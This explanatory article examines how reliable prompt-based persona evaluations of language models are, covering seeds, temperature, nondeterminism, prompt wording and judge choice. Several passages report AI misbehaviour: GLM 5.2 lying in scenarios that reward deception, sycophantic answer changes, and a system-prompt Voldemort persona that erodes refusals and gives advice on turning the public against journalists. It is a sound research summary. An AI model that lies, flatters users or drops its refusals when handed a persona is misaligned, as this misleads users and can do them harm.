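# How reliable are prompt-based persona evaluations? Single models, single seeds and single judges

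## How a persona evaluation turns prompts into a score

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most models will take on a character when asked, such as a cowboy, a nurse or Lord Voldemort. The text that assigns the character is called the persona prompt. It usually sits in the system prompt, the block of instructions a model receives before a user's first message. A prompt-based persona evaluation gives a model a persona prompt, puts questions or tasks to it, and scores the answers. The resulting persona score may measure a personality trait, how faithfully the model stays in character, or how often it does something specific, such as helping with a harmful request.

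Developers use these scores to check whether a product's character stays consistent, social scientists to decide whether models can stand in for human respondents, and safety researchers to learn whether a model assigned a villain's role also acts like a villain. Many published scores come from one model, one pass through the questions, one wording and one automatic judge. How much to trust them depends on how much they would change if the evaluator had made different choices.

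### From prompt to number

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical pipeline. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote 200 character descriptions. For each one, it picked fitting settings from a pool of 150 and wrote questions for those settings. Each persona had 50 of these questions, or items, with ten for each of five tasks such as justifying an action or keeping to the character's way of speaking. The model under test received a system prompt that named the persona and asked for answers that matched the persona's knowledge and abilities, then answered every item. Two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, served as judges. Each read the question, the answer and a rubric (a written scoring guide) that gave a description and a sample answer for every mark from 1 to 5. The score was the average of the two judges' marks.

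In symbols, let y(i, k, j) be the mark that judge j gives to the k-th response to item i. With I items, K responses to each and J judges, the persona score is

S = (1 / (I × K × J)) × Σ y(i, k, j),

where the sum runs over every item, response and judge. Averaging discards a good deal. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, came last of the ten models in PersonaGym with 3.64 out of 5, yet its task scores ran from 2.47 for justifying actions to 4.94 for avoiding toxic replies. Samuel and colleagues put the low marks down to its resistance to taking on certain personas, which nobody could guess from the 3.64.

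### Sampling, temperature and seed

The responses that enter this average are random draws. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software picks one according to those probabilities. Each finished response is one sample, and a second sample for the same item may differ from the first. The difference can be large because the model predicts each new token from the text so far, so one different word at the start can turn a refusal into an answer in character.

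Temperature sets how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature T before turning scores into probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T). Suppose a model playing a villain can open its reply in only two ways, and at T = 1 it stays in character 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. The odds of staying in character are 4 to 1. At T = 0.5 they rise to 16 to 1, and the model refuses about 6% of the time. At T = 2 they fall to 2 to 1, and it refuses about 33% of the time. The refusal rate changes even though the model and the persona prompt stay the same. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

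The random numbers used in the draw come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt and settings, a model should in principle give the same response again, but in practice the match is approximate. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes seeded outputs as mostly identical. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to each response, which changes when the company alters the model's weights or its servers. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* adds that a higher limit on response length generally makes responses less reproducible. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that the company now marks the parameter as deprecated in its Chat Completions interface.

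Rerunning an evaluation with the same fixed seed repeats the same draw, which may still be atypical. If nobody set a seed, a "single-seed" score comes from one draw per item with no recorded seed.

### What one run holds fixed

A run is one complete pass through an evaluation, with every item answered and scored. At least five conditions are fixed before it starts: the model version, the seed, the wording of the persona prompt, the items, and the judge with its rubric. Measurement theorists call a condition like these, which could have been set differently, a facet.

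The model version is easy to overlook because the name on an interface can stay the same while the system behind it changes. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a blog post from July 2026, reports a test in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was asked who it was without a persona prompt. On 17 July it claimed to be Claude, Anthropic's model, in 4 of 10 runs. On 20 July the same endpoint answered "Kimi" in 10 of 10 runs, and 40 re-sampled answers contained no claims to be Claude. The post tentatively attributes the change to a fix by the provider. A test run on only one of those dates would have produced a finding about "Kimi K3" that did not hold on the other.

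### Three kinds of persona evaluation

In the oldest of the three kinds of persona evaluation, the model fills in a questionnaire written for people, for example rating from 1 to 5 how well "talkative" describes it. A published key converts the ratings into trait scores, so no judge is needed. In the second kind, which includes PersonaGym, the model writes free text and a judge scores it. The third kind runs the same tasks with and without the persona prompt and measures the difference in scores, called the persona effect.

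Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested the same personas with both questionnaires and a judge model. They gave five models roles such as economist, introvert or economic left-winger, and had them complete surveys and write essays, social-media posts and chat replies over five runs. The judge, GPT-4o, classified the free text. On 100 examples, its labels agreed with the researchers' own at a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Political personas were less consistent than happy or sad ones, partly because a chat about hobbies and favourite music gives a model little opportunity to express political views.

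The with-and-without design looks cleanest because it cancels out whatever the model would have done anyway, but the result depends on what "without" means. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, in scenarios that openly reward a lie. The model lied 63–69% of the time with an empty system prompt and 22% with the single line "You are Claude", a persona effect of more than 40 percentage points. With a system prompt that contained only the date, it lied 43% of the time, and measured against that baseline the effect is about half as large. A generic "helpful assistant" prompt, the ChatGPT identity and GLM's own name all gave rates between 20% and 40%, so hardly any of the drop is specific to the Claude identity.

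Different kinds of measurement can also contradict one another about the same persona. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told models to be agreeable and measured the result by questionnaire and by behaviour. Self-reported agreeableness rose steeply (a regression coefficient of 3.95, p < .001). Sycophancy, measured as the model's readiness to abandon its answer to a moral dilemma once a user disagreed, did not change significantly (0.03, p = 0.67). An evaluator using only one of these measures would have judged the persona prompt effective or ineffective depending on which one they chose.

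### A score can be stable and wrong

Repeating an evaluation tests the reliability of its score, which is how far the score stays the same when factors that should not matter, such as the seed, change. It does not test validity, which is how far the score measures what its users say it measures.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and put each to 25 models 30 times, without persona prompts. The scores were highly reliable by the usual standards. Items on the same scale rose and fell together (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and normally runs from 0 to 1, was at least .930), and scores from different runs correlated at .965 or higher. He then had 151 people rate samples of the same models'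 free text on the same qualities. The models' self-reports correlated with these human ratings at only .09 on average.

Noise in the human ratings does not explain the gap. Those ratings were most reliable for guardedness, a model's tendency to be cautious and refuse, yet their correlation with the models' self-descriptions was −.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people found it slightly more so. Thirty more runs would have measured the same misleading self-description more precisely. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, but with only 25 models that estimate is still compatible with zero.

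Persona prompts can make an evaluation more reliable without making it more valid. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 30 character descriptions each and compared the results with runs that varied only technical settings and the default system prompt. With the personas, self-reports were more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But for every model whose self-reports had failed to predict its behaviour across conversations, they still failed to do so with the personas.

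The same experiments also gave some support for questionnaires. When the questions were about intentions regarding one specific behaviour rather than broad personality, and the task followed in the same conversation, self-report and behaviour correlated at .40 across three of the four tasks, about as strongly as in people. When the questionnaire and task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from .67 to .53 for honesty and from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the sycophancy result as priming, with the model acting on answers still visible in its context. A questionnaire score that is valid for one use can therefore be invalid for another.

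When an evaluation simulates human respondents, high consistency may even be a sign that the simulation is inaccurate. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models and found that their survey answers were more coherent and less varied than those of real people. A statistical baseline with no language model matched the human distributions, correlations and reliability better than every model did.

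### Personascope

In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an evaluation in enough detail to show all the fixed choices. They call it work in progress. They test each configuration, which combines one model, one persona and one way of inducing the persona, on 30 items. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sorts every response into a category of the item's rubric, and the item's score is the share of responses in the target category. Most configurations had 8 sampled responses per item, so one changed response moves that item's score by 0.125.

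One item asks the model to step out of any character and say, as the language model it actually is, who it is. "I am Lord Voldemort" counts as 1, and an admission of being an AI counts as 0. Items of this sort feed the first metric, Persona-Adoption Depth. It has five components:

- how often the model identifies as the persona
- how rarely it calls itself an AI
- how rarely it admits to playing a role
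- how well the persona holds under pressure
- how far the persona displaces the assistant

The second metric, Value Drift, has six components: the drop in refusals of harmful requests, in-character engagement with such requests, erosion of refusals over a nine-turn conversation, misaligned answers on each of two sets of value questions, and in-character claims to knowledge the persona could not have, such as Voldemort claiming to have mastered modern Python. Five of the six concern refusals or alignment, so the metric mainly measures drift towards harm. A model that fully adopts the persona of Marie Curie can therefore score near zero. The evaluation also records other items, including personality inventories and guesses about whether the conversation is a test, but neither metric includes them.

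The models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, and the personas were Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so it judged its own answers as well as those of the other models. The team also compared four ways of giving GPT-4.1 the Voldemort persona: a system prompt, 32 biographical examples in the context, fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights), and a gated fine-tune in which the persona appears only when a special tag is present. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in context refused, while the version with a system prompt spoke like a villain and advised turning the public against them.

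| Voldemort on GPT-4.1, set by | Depth, GPT-4.1 as judge | Depth, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Drift, GPT-4.1 as judge | Drift, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Gated fine-tune, tag present | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Plain fine-tune | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

To the team's surprise, a short system prompt matched or beat the fine-tune on depth, but only on models that accept roles readily. The system-prompt Voldemort reached a depth of 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.35 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude often answered the identity questions as an assistant and seldom refused them outright. It identified as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues suggest Anthropic's character training as the likely cause, but they cannot test this with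 their data.

A persona could also score high on depth with little drift. "Spiral", a mystical persona that a short seed text brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 on depth, while the model refused all 40 harmful prompts and scored at least 94 out of 100 on both sets of value questions. No configuration showed high drift with little adoption.

The wording of the items mattered a great deal, and several early findings collapsed when the team replaced leading questions with open ones. The gated fine-tune's score on one probe, which invited the model to step out of character and describe itself as a subordinate aide, fell from 0.80 to 0.00. The rate at which Voldemort rationalised claims from inside the persona fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and the rate at which gated configurations acknowledged playing a role fell from 0.95 to 0.45. That last drop improves the persona's depth score, because depth measures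 how *rarely* a model admits to a role, so leading questions do not inflate every score. Two of the three cases concern gated configurations, and none is a plain persona prompt on Claude or Llama. The headline figures all use the open wordings.

The team ran three checks of its own. The first used a second judge, whose scores appear in the table. It changed depth by no more than 0.01 and kept the methods in the same order. On drift, it scored the system prompt lower and the two weakest methods higher, which narrowed the gap between the extremes from 0.55 to 0.46. The second check reworded the persona prompt. Four versions with an instruction to stay in character, including the original, gave depths of 0.91 to 0.99 and drifts of 0.56 to 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." on its own still gave a depth of 0.85, but its drift was only 0.18, so most of the harmful behaviour came with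 the instruction rather than the name. The third check raised the number of samples from 8 to 32 for the four configurations in the table, and the team judged the small-sample estimates reasonably stable.

The team acknowledges that the confidence intervals around the scores are narrower than the real uncertainty. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the sampled prompts at random many times and recomputes the score each time. This captures variation between prompts within one configuration, but not variation in the judge's verdicts, variation between training runs for the fine-tuned versions, or variation between wordings, which the team calls substantial. The intervals also don't account for refusals, which matters most for Claude.

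All three checks used Voldemort on GPT-4.1. Claude's 0.35 comes from 8 samples per item, one persona wording and one judge. The gap of 0.61 between Claude and Llama is much larger than any change in depth that a new wording or judge produced on GPT-4.1, so those two models would probably keep their order. But GPT-4.1 scored 0.99, which left almost no room to rise, and a model that half-accepts a role may respond far more to a change of phrasing. The drift of 0.64 is less certain, since leaving out one instruction reduced it by more than two thirds. Each check also changed only one choice. Which of Personascope's findings would hold with a different seed, wording, set of items, judge or model version?

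## Random seeds and repeated sampling

The seed is the easiest of these choices to vary, because the evaluator only has to rerun the evaluation without changing anything else. How much the score changes depends on how many items it averages over, how the evaluator marks them and which model answers.

### What a seed controls

A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling but not the token probabilities, which the provider's hardware computes through billions of additions and multiplications. If the probabilities shift slightly, the same random numbers can pick a different token.

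Evaluators often can't set a seed. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran a set of reasoning tests 30 times per configuration without fixing seeds. They report that most of the providers they used offer no seed parameter.

Even where a seed is available, it may repeat an unusual draw. For the model that refuses to play a villain 20% of the time, about one seed in five leads to a refusal. An evaluator who picks one of those seeds and reruns the item ten times will see ten refusals, and may conclude that the model never accepts the role. Ten different seeds would give about two refusals. Recording a seed helps with finding a bug or checking someone else's result, but estimating how the model usually behaves requires different seeds.

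The seeds discussed so far control sampling. Fine-tuning has its own seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, so fine-tuning on the same data with two different training seeds produces two different models. A persona prompt changes no weights, so training seeds matter only when someone compares a prompted persona with a fine-tuned one, as Personascope does with Voldemort. Drawing more samples from one fine-tuned Voldemort gives a more precise score for that model but can't show how a second fine-tune would have scored.

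### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy.

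The text varied much more than the answers. On European history questions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 81% of questions but wrote exactly the same text for only 9%. Longer responses tended to be less stable. Persona evaluations that use free text may therefore vary more between runs than multiple-choice tests, though some of that variation won't affect the scores if the judge gives different wordings the same mark. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), between 1% and 7% of outputs at temperature 0 differed as text, yet a judge model treated more than 99% as equivalent. Those data-processing tasks had fairly definite answers, whereas a changed word can more easily change the mark given to a persona response such as a villain's monologue.

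The differences begin with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits for each number, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in language models. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1.

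Errors of this size matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. When it ran the same question on a different set-up, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore chose a different word, and the rest of its answer followed from that word.

The order of the additions changes because providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the hardware divides up the work. Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the company attributes the differences to changing server load, which changes the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given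 batch, but users can't choose which batch their request joins. Consistent with this account, Atil and colleagues got identical results every time when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual serving optimisations.

Another cause is prefix caching, in which a server stores its work on the opening of a prompt and reuses it for later requests with the same opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies caching with each request sent alone, so other users' requests could not have affected the results. Caching can often apply in persona evaluations because every item begins with the same system prompt. The paper also cites earlier work in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

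How much a model's accuracy varies with hardware and batch size depends heavily on the model. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics-card type, number of cards and batch size. On a maths contest, the accuracy of one reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before answering, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations, compared with less than 2 points for the two ordinary chat models. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to practically zero for all four models.

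Providers could remove much of this variation. Some serving software now offers "batch-invariant" routines, which give the same result whatever else is in the batch, but they are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a scheduling-based method with less overhead. For now, an evaluator who uses a commercial interface should expect some variation at any temperature.

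Even a perfectly repeatable run at temperature 0 may not show how a model behaves for users. A model that refuses 20% of the time at temperature 1 would never refuse at temperature 0 if its most likely opening always stays in character. If people use the model at temperature 1, the evaluator needs repeated samples at that temperature.

### How far off a single item can be

Suppose an item's score is the share of K responses that fall into a target category, as in Personascope. If the true rate is p and the responses are independent, the standard error of the observed rate is

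SE = √(p × (1 − p) / K).

For a proportion of p = 0.75, the standard error is about 0.15 with 8 independent responses and 0.08 with 32, so four times as many responses halve the error.

The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, using the observed rate in place of p. It works badly for small samples. For 6 responses out of 8 it runs from 0.45 to 1.05, although no rate can exceed 1. For 8 out of 8 the estimated error is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from p itself. With r as the observed rate and z = 1.96, its limits are

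(r + z²/2K ± z × √(r(1 − r)/K + z²/4K²)) / (1 + z²/K).

| Responses in the target category | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.93 |
| 24 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.87 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 0 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| 0 of 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.11 |

Counts of zero harmful answers matter most for safety, because a persona that gives none in 8 attempts could still give one almost a third of the time.

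A persona effect on a single item is even less certain, because the scores with and without the persona both contain error. If 6 of 8 responses hit the target with the persona and 3 of 8 without it, the difference is 0.375 with a standard error of about 0.23, which is compatible with no effect.

### Why averages move less

Most persona scores average over many items, and chance errors on different items partly cancel. If item i has true rate pᵢ, the standard error of an average over I items with K responses each is

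SE = (1 / I) × √(Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / K).

With 30 items that all have a true rate of 0.75 and 8 responses each, the error falls from 0.15 for one item to 0.028 for the average. This is why Personascope's overall scores could stay reasonably stable when the number of samples rose from 8 to 32, even though the interval around any single item is wide. Quoting one striking probe from such an evaluation loses the benefit of averaging.

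Items on which the model always does the same thing add no noise. If it stays in character every time on half of the 30 items and half the time on the others, the average is still 0.75, but the standard error drops to 0.023. A calculation that uses only the average rate therefore gives the largest standard error that independent draws could produce, and the real one is usually smaller. Both standard errors apply only to reruns of the same 30 items, and a new set could move the score much further.

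### Small and large differences between runs

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a persona test among the evaluations that have repeated their runs, and it found very little variation between them. It had models play the human user in a conversation with a chatbot, given a short description of the user's goal and manner. Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, rated each conversation's similarity to one by a real user from 0 to 1. The evaluation was repeated with five seeds on one dataset and three seeds on each of three others. For three models on four datasets, the standard deviation between runs was never more than 0.016. The ranking held in 11 of these 12 cases, and the exception was a near-tie between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, whose scores differed by 0.004.

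In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found a much larger spread when they ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same configuration. In this benchmark, which does not involve personas, a model works through 95 tasks with software tools and a judge model decides whether it succeeded. The success rate ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%.

| | MirrorBench | LiveMCPBench |
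|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3 or 5 per model and dataset | 23 |
| Items per run | 195 to 200 conversations | 95 tasks |
| Mark for each item | similarity from 0 to 1 | pass or fail |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.000 to 0.016 | 0.054 |

MirrorBench reports a standard deviation of 0.000, to three decimal places, for all three models on the dataset it ran with five seeds. Each score averages 195 conversations. If changes in different conversations were independent, the mark for a typical conversation can have varied by no more than about 0.007 from seed to seed, so the models must have produced nearly the same text every time. The likely explanation is the temperature, which a caption elsewhere in the paper gives as 0. If the repeated runs also used that setting, changing the seed would have had almost no effect. The result would then show that MirrorBench is repeatable at temperature 0,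 but not how much scores vary at the temperatures people normally use. The paper's main comparison of models uses one seed.

Chance alone could produce most of the 18.9-point gap between the best and worst of the 23 runs on LiveMCPBench. If each of the 95 tasks were an independent draw with a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation between runs would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, and the best and worst of 23 runs would lie about 18 points apart on average. Vaghasiya and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

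The team identifies two sources of randomness: the model's own behaviour and the judge, which writes new marking criteria for each task in every run. Both can affect each task separately, in which case the 4.7 already includes their effect. A real excess over that figure would need a cause that affects many tasks in the same run, such as a tool being offline for an hour.

Twenty-three runs are too few to tell whether scores vary more than independent draws would produce. If run scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 5.4 points from 23 runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 4.2 to 7.6. That range includes 4.7, the maximum for independent tasks, but the expected value is lower when tasks differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. If the model always succeeded on half of them, independent draws would give a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, and the excess would be real.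 The success rate on each task across the 23 runs could distinguish these cases, but the run totals can't.

A single LiveMCPBench run has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Vaghasiya and colleagues are right that this is enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

### How one run can reverse a ranking

ReasonBENCH measured how often such reversals happen among 12 models and, separately, among ten strategies for getting one model to reason, such as sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote. On a set of 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model outscored its nearest rival in 88%. A researcher who ran each of the top two strategies once would therefore have had nearly a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one score higher.

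Averaging even a few runs makes a comparison more reliable. If run scores are roughly normal, a 77% chance of coming out ahead in a single run means that the true gap is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Comparing averages of five runs would raise that chance to about 95%. Across ReasonBENCH, the typical 95% interval shrank from about 5 points wide with three runs to less than 2 with 30.

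Lowering the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation between runs. For the strategies the team retested, the spread was similar to that at 0.7, and sometimes wider. Part of the variation at temperature 0 may come from random choices built into the strategies, which a plain persona prompt doesn't have.

The team also split the variation in item scores by source. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 1.2% of it in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. These figures cover only shifts that raise or lower an entire run, so they are consistent with the reversals. About a quarter of the variation had no identified source, and that quarter would include single items that come out differently from one run to the next. These item-level changes alone can reverse the order of runs of 100 questions.

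An estimate of noise from one model may not apply to another. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, had five models solve problems from the same eight programming contests three times and converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third, while Kimi K2's stayed within 30 points. Elo ratings exaggerate small changes, but all five models were rated on the same scale. For another model, one solved problem moved its rating in a single contest by 1,348 points. A persona evaluator who repeats runs only on a stable model and assumes the same margin of error for the rest could badly underestimate the noise in some of them.

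### What more seeds leave unchanged

Averaging over more seeds reduces only the variation between runs. If every run uses the same judge, persona wording and items, any error these introduce is the same each time, so more seeds bring the average closer to a score that still includes that error.

In MirrorBench, Hathidara and colleagues measured a similarity score of 0.554 with five different seeds when GPT-4o played the user. When they changed only the judge, the score for the same model ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81. The score fell to 0.156 when they kept the judge but removed the description of the user's goal from the prompt.

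## The wording of the persona and of the questions

An evaluator can tell a model to be Lord Voldemort by writing "You are Lord Voldemort", "Answer as Lord Voldemort would" or a page of biography, and could defend any of these as the same persona. An evaluation that uses only one of them has a sample of one persona prompt, however many responses it collects. The evaluator makes similar choices about how to phrase and order the questions and which answer format to use, such as a digit from 1 to 5 or a list of lettered options.

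Evaluators can draw seeds at random, but there is no complete list of wordings to draw from, so they have to decide which texts count as equivalent. How stable a score looks depends on that decision. In Personascope, the bare sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." led to far less drift than the versions with an instruction to stay in character. The score is therefore unstable if all of these texts count as one persona. If the instruction counts as part of the persona, the versions that include it give a fairly stable score, and the bare sentence is a single measurement of a different persona.

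Asking more questions removes some wording errors but not others. Suppose the score on item i is

yᵢ = mᵢ + a + bᵢ,

where mᵢ is the item's average over all acceptable wordings, a is a shift caused by the persona prompt or the answer format, and bᵢ is a shift caused by the phrasing of that one item. The average over I items still contains all of a. The bᵢ partly cancel, and if they are independent with standard deviation σ, they leave an error of only σ / √I. An odd phrasing of one question therefore does limited damage in a long questionnaire, whereas an odd persona prompt can distort every answer.

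### PERSIST

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) tested question order and phrasing on an unusually large scale. Its framework, PERSIST, uses two questionnaires designed for people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements about openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and the Short Dark Triad has 27 statements about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model receives one statement at a time, such as "Is talkative", and must reply with a single digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In most of the experiments, the earlier statements and answers stay in the conversation.

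The team put the statements into 250 random orders. They also had a model write 100 paraphrases of each statement, which two of the authors checked and improved. Five personas took the questionnaires: a plain assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk, and two characters based on diagnostic criteria for antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia. In total the team collected over 2 million responses.

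The models ranged from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper's abstract gives the number of models as 25 and its methods section gives 29, without explaining the difference. The list comes to 25 without the two Claude models and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, which were used only in an experiment on reasoning. The paraphrase test covered 23 models, only four of which had 50 billion parameters or more.

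Most experiments ran at temperature 0 with the seed set to 42, so the spread in answers comes almost entirely from order and phrasing. The comparison of models with and without step-by-step reasoning used a temperature of 0.6 instead. Reasoning made the answers more variable, but a model that reasons also makes many more random draws before it answers, so that result mixes the effects of question order and sampling.

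The main measure is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question across runs. It was lower for larger models, but even those above 400 billion parameters stayed above 0.3 on the 5-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The answers were about as variable after the team adapted statements that make little sense for a language model, such as by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", so those statements don't explain the spread.

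Answers varied less with the teacher and monk personas than with the assistant persona, and more with the schizophrenia persona. The abstract describes misaligned personas in general as significantly more variable than the assistant, but the difference for the antisocial persona was not significant (p = 0.26).

Question order can affect a model's answer only if the earlier questions are still in its context, so asking each question in a new conversation removes order effects. It can also make small models less sensitive to phrasing. When Tosato and colleagues compared paraphrased questions with and without the earlier conversation, the answers of models under 50 billion parameters varied much less without it. The answers of the four larger models varied more without it, so for them a new conversation for each question may make phrasing matter more.

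Phrasing also increased the spread of those four models beyond the effect of reordering alone, but it did not do so for the 19 smaller ones. The paper reports p-values below 0.01 and 0.001 for the large models. The signed-rank test used for the conversation comparison can't produce a p-value below 0.125 with only four models, so the tests presumably count individual questions as data points. The results are good evidence about these four models but weak evidence about large models in general.

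### From single questions to trait scores

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their figure of 0.3 describes single questions, though, and evaluators usually report traits, which average eight to ten questions in these inventories. If each of n questions has a standard deviation of σ and any two of them have errors that correlate at r, the standard deviation of the trait score is

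σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n).

With nine questions and σ = 0.3, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation between question errors | Standard deviation of the trait score |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 (identical) | 0.30 |

Errors on different questions are probably not independent in PERSIST, because question order can change an answer by changing which answers came before it. A model that happens to get "Is talkative" first and gives it a 3 may then stick to that answer and give "Is outgoing, sociable" a 3 as well. Errors from paraphrasing are more likely to be independent when each question has its own conversation.

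The Big Five Inventory measures extraversion with "Is talkative" but also with reverse-worded questions such as "Tends to be quiet", where agreement lowers the score. If a change of order makes the model agree more with everything, the two kinds of question move the trait score in opposite directions and much of the error cancels. But if the change makes the model describe itself more favourably, both kinds of question raise its agreeableness score and the error doesn't cancel.

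The paper shows the spread of trait scores only as error bars in its charts, so readers can't tell from its printed numbers which row of the table applies. For the largest models, a spread of 0.1 to 0.3 would be too small to obscure a persona effect of 2 points but large enough to obscure one of 0.2. The experiments also can't show that architecture is the cause, because all the models share the same broad design.

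### Two opposite conclusions from 2023

Researchers had already disagreed about this in 2023, using models that are now long out of date. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 a questionnaire with 60 questions per trait. They took three prompts from earlier studies, each of which had used only one. The first offered lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The second offered numbered options from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The third simply asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). At a temperature close to 0, ChatGPT's average scores were:

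| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Number from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 |

The average openness score moved by 1.9 points, far more than the uncertainty of less than 0.1 that independent errors on the 60 questions would leave. All five traits fell together, including neuroticism, so the model seems to have used the scale differently rather than described a different personality. This is the shared shift *a* from the formula above, and asking 600 questions per trait wouldn't have removed it.

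When Gupta and colleagues swapped the meanings of 1 and 5 in the third prompt, all five of ChatGPT's averages rose by between 0.5 and 1.1 points, as would happen if ChatGPT tended to give similar digits whatever they meant. Across all the comparisons of prompts and option orders, 29 of 30 differences were statistically significant for ChatGPT and 19 of 30 for the largest Llama 2. Gupta and colleagues recommended against using these questionnaires to measure a model's personality.

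Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They gave the Big Five Inventory in 2,500 settings, covering every combination of five instructions, five phrasings of the questions, ten languages, five styles of option label and two option orders. The instructions included versions of all three prompts that Gupta and colleagues had used. GPT-3.5-Turbo's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.38 to 0.44 across the settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. The team judged the model's scores reliable because they varied less than people's.

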